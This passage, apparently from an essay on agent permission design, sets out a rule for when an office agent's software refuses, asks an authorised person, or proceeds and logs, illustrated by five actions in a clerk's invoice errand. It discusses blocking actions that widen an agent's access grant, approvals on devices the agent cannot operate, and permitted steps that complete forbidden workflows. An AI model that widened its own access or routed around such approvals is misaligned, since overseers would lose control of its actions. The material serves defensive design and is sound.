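The studies favour prompts that are rare, concrete and out of the agent's reach. Anthropic designed its classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. For a company's agent, whether the action widens the grant matters too, which leads to this rule:

- If the company prohibits the action, the software refuses it without a prompt. Asking would only give an attacker a chance at a careless yes.
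- If the action would widen the grant, the software asks someone with the authority to give that access, on a device the agent can't operate.
- If the grant covers the action, the software asks only when the action is hard to undo, affects other people or money, and depends on a detail that the task leaves open.
- Otherwise the agent goes ahead, and the system logs what it did.

Five actions from the clerk's errand show how the rule works:

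| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Widens the grant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the three overdue invoices | It changes nothing | The agent and its vendor | No | No prompt |
| Email the list to the only controller in the directory | No | One colleague | No | No prompt, because the clerk has already asked for this |
| Email the list when the directory shows two controllers | No | One colleague, possibly the wrong one | No | The clerk picks one |
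| Open a customer's contract to check a disputed due date | The agent can't unread it | The agent and its vendor | Yes, by one document | The clerk approves that contract for this task, if the clerk may share it with the agent |
| Connect an outside reporting service to the finance system | Someone can revoke the access but can't recover copied data | Another company, and possibly every invoice | Yes, beyond the task | The finance system's administrator decides on a separate device, after seeing the scope and expiry date |

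In the second row, the clerk doesn't have to approve the email again, even though nobody can recall it once it's sent, because the clerk has already named the recipient and the contents. A second question would mostly train the clerk to click yes. PAuth uses similar reasoning when it treats a signed task as approval for the calls that follow from it. The mail system still has to check the recipient.

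When a prompt appears, it should describe the action's effect in plain words and state whether it can be reversed, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. It can also connect the request to earlier steps, as an experimental interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) does. "Send one email" sounds harmless if the clerk can't see that the agent has just read the customer list. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer.

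On most mornings, the clerk's errand would produce no approval prompts. If the agent needs access to the contract at six o'clock and nobody is there to approve it, it can send the controller the list with the due date marked as disputed. The clerk can then decide at half past eight whether to allow access.
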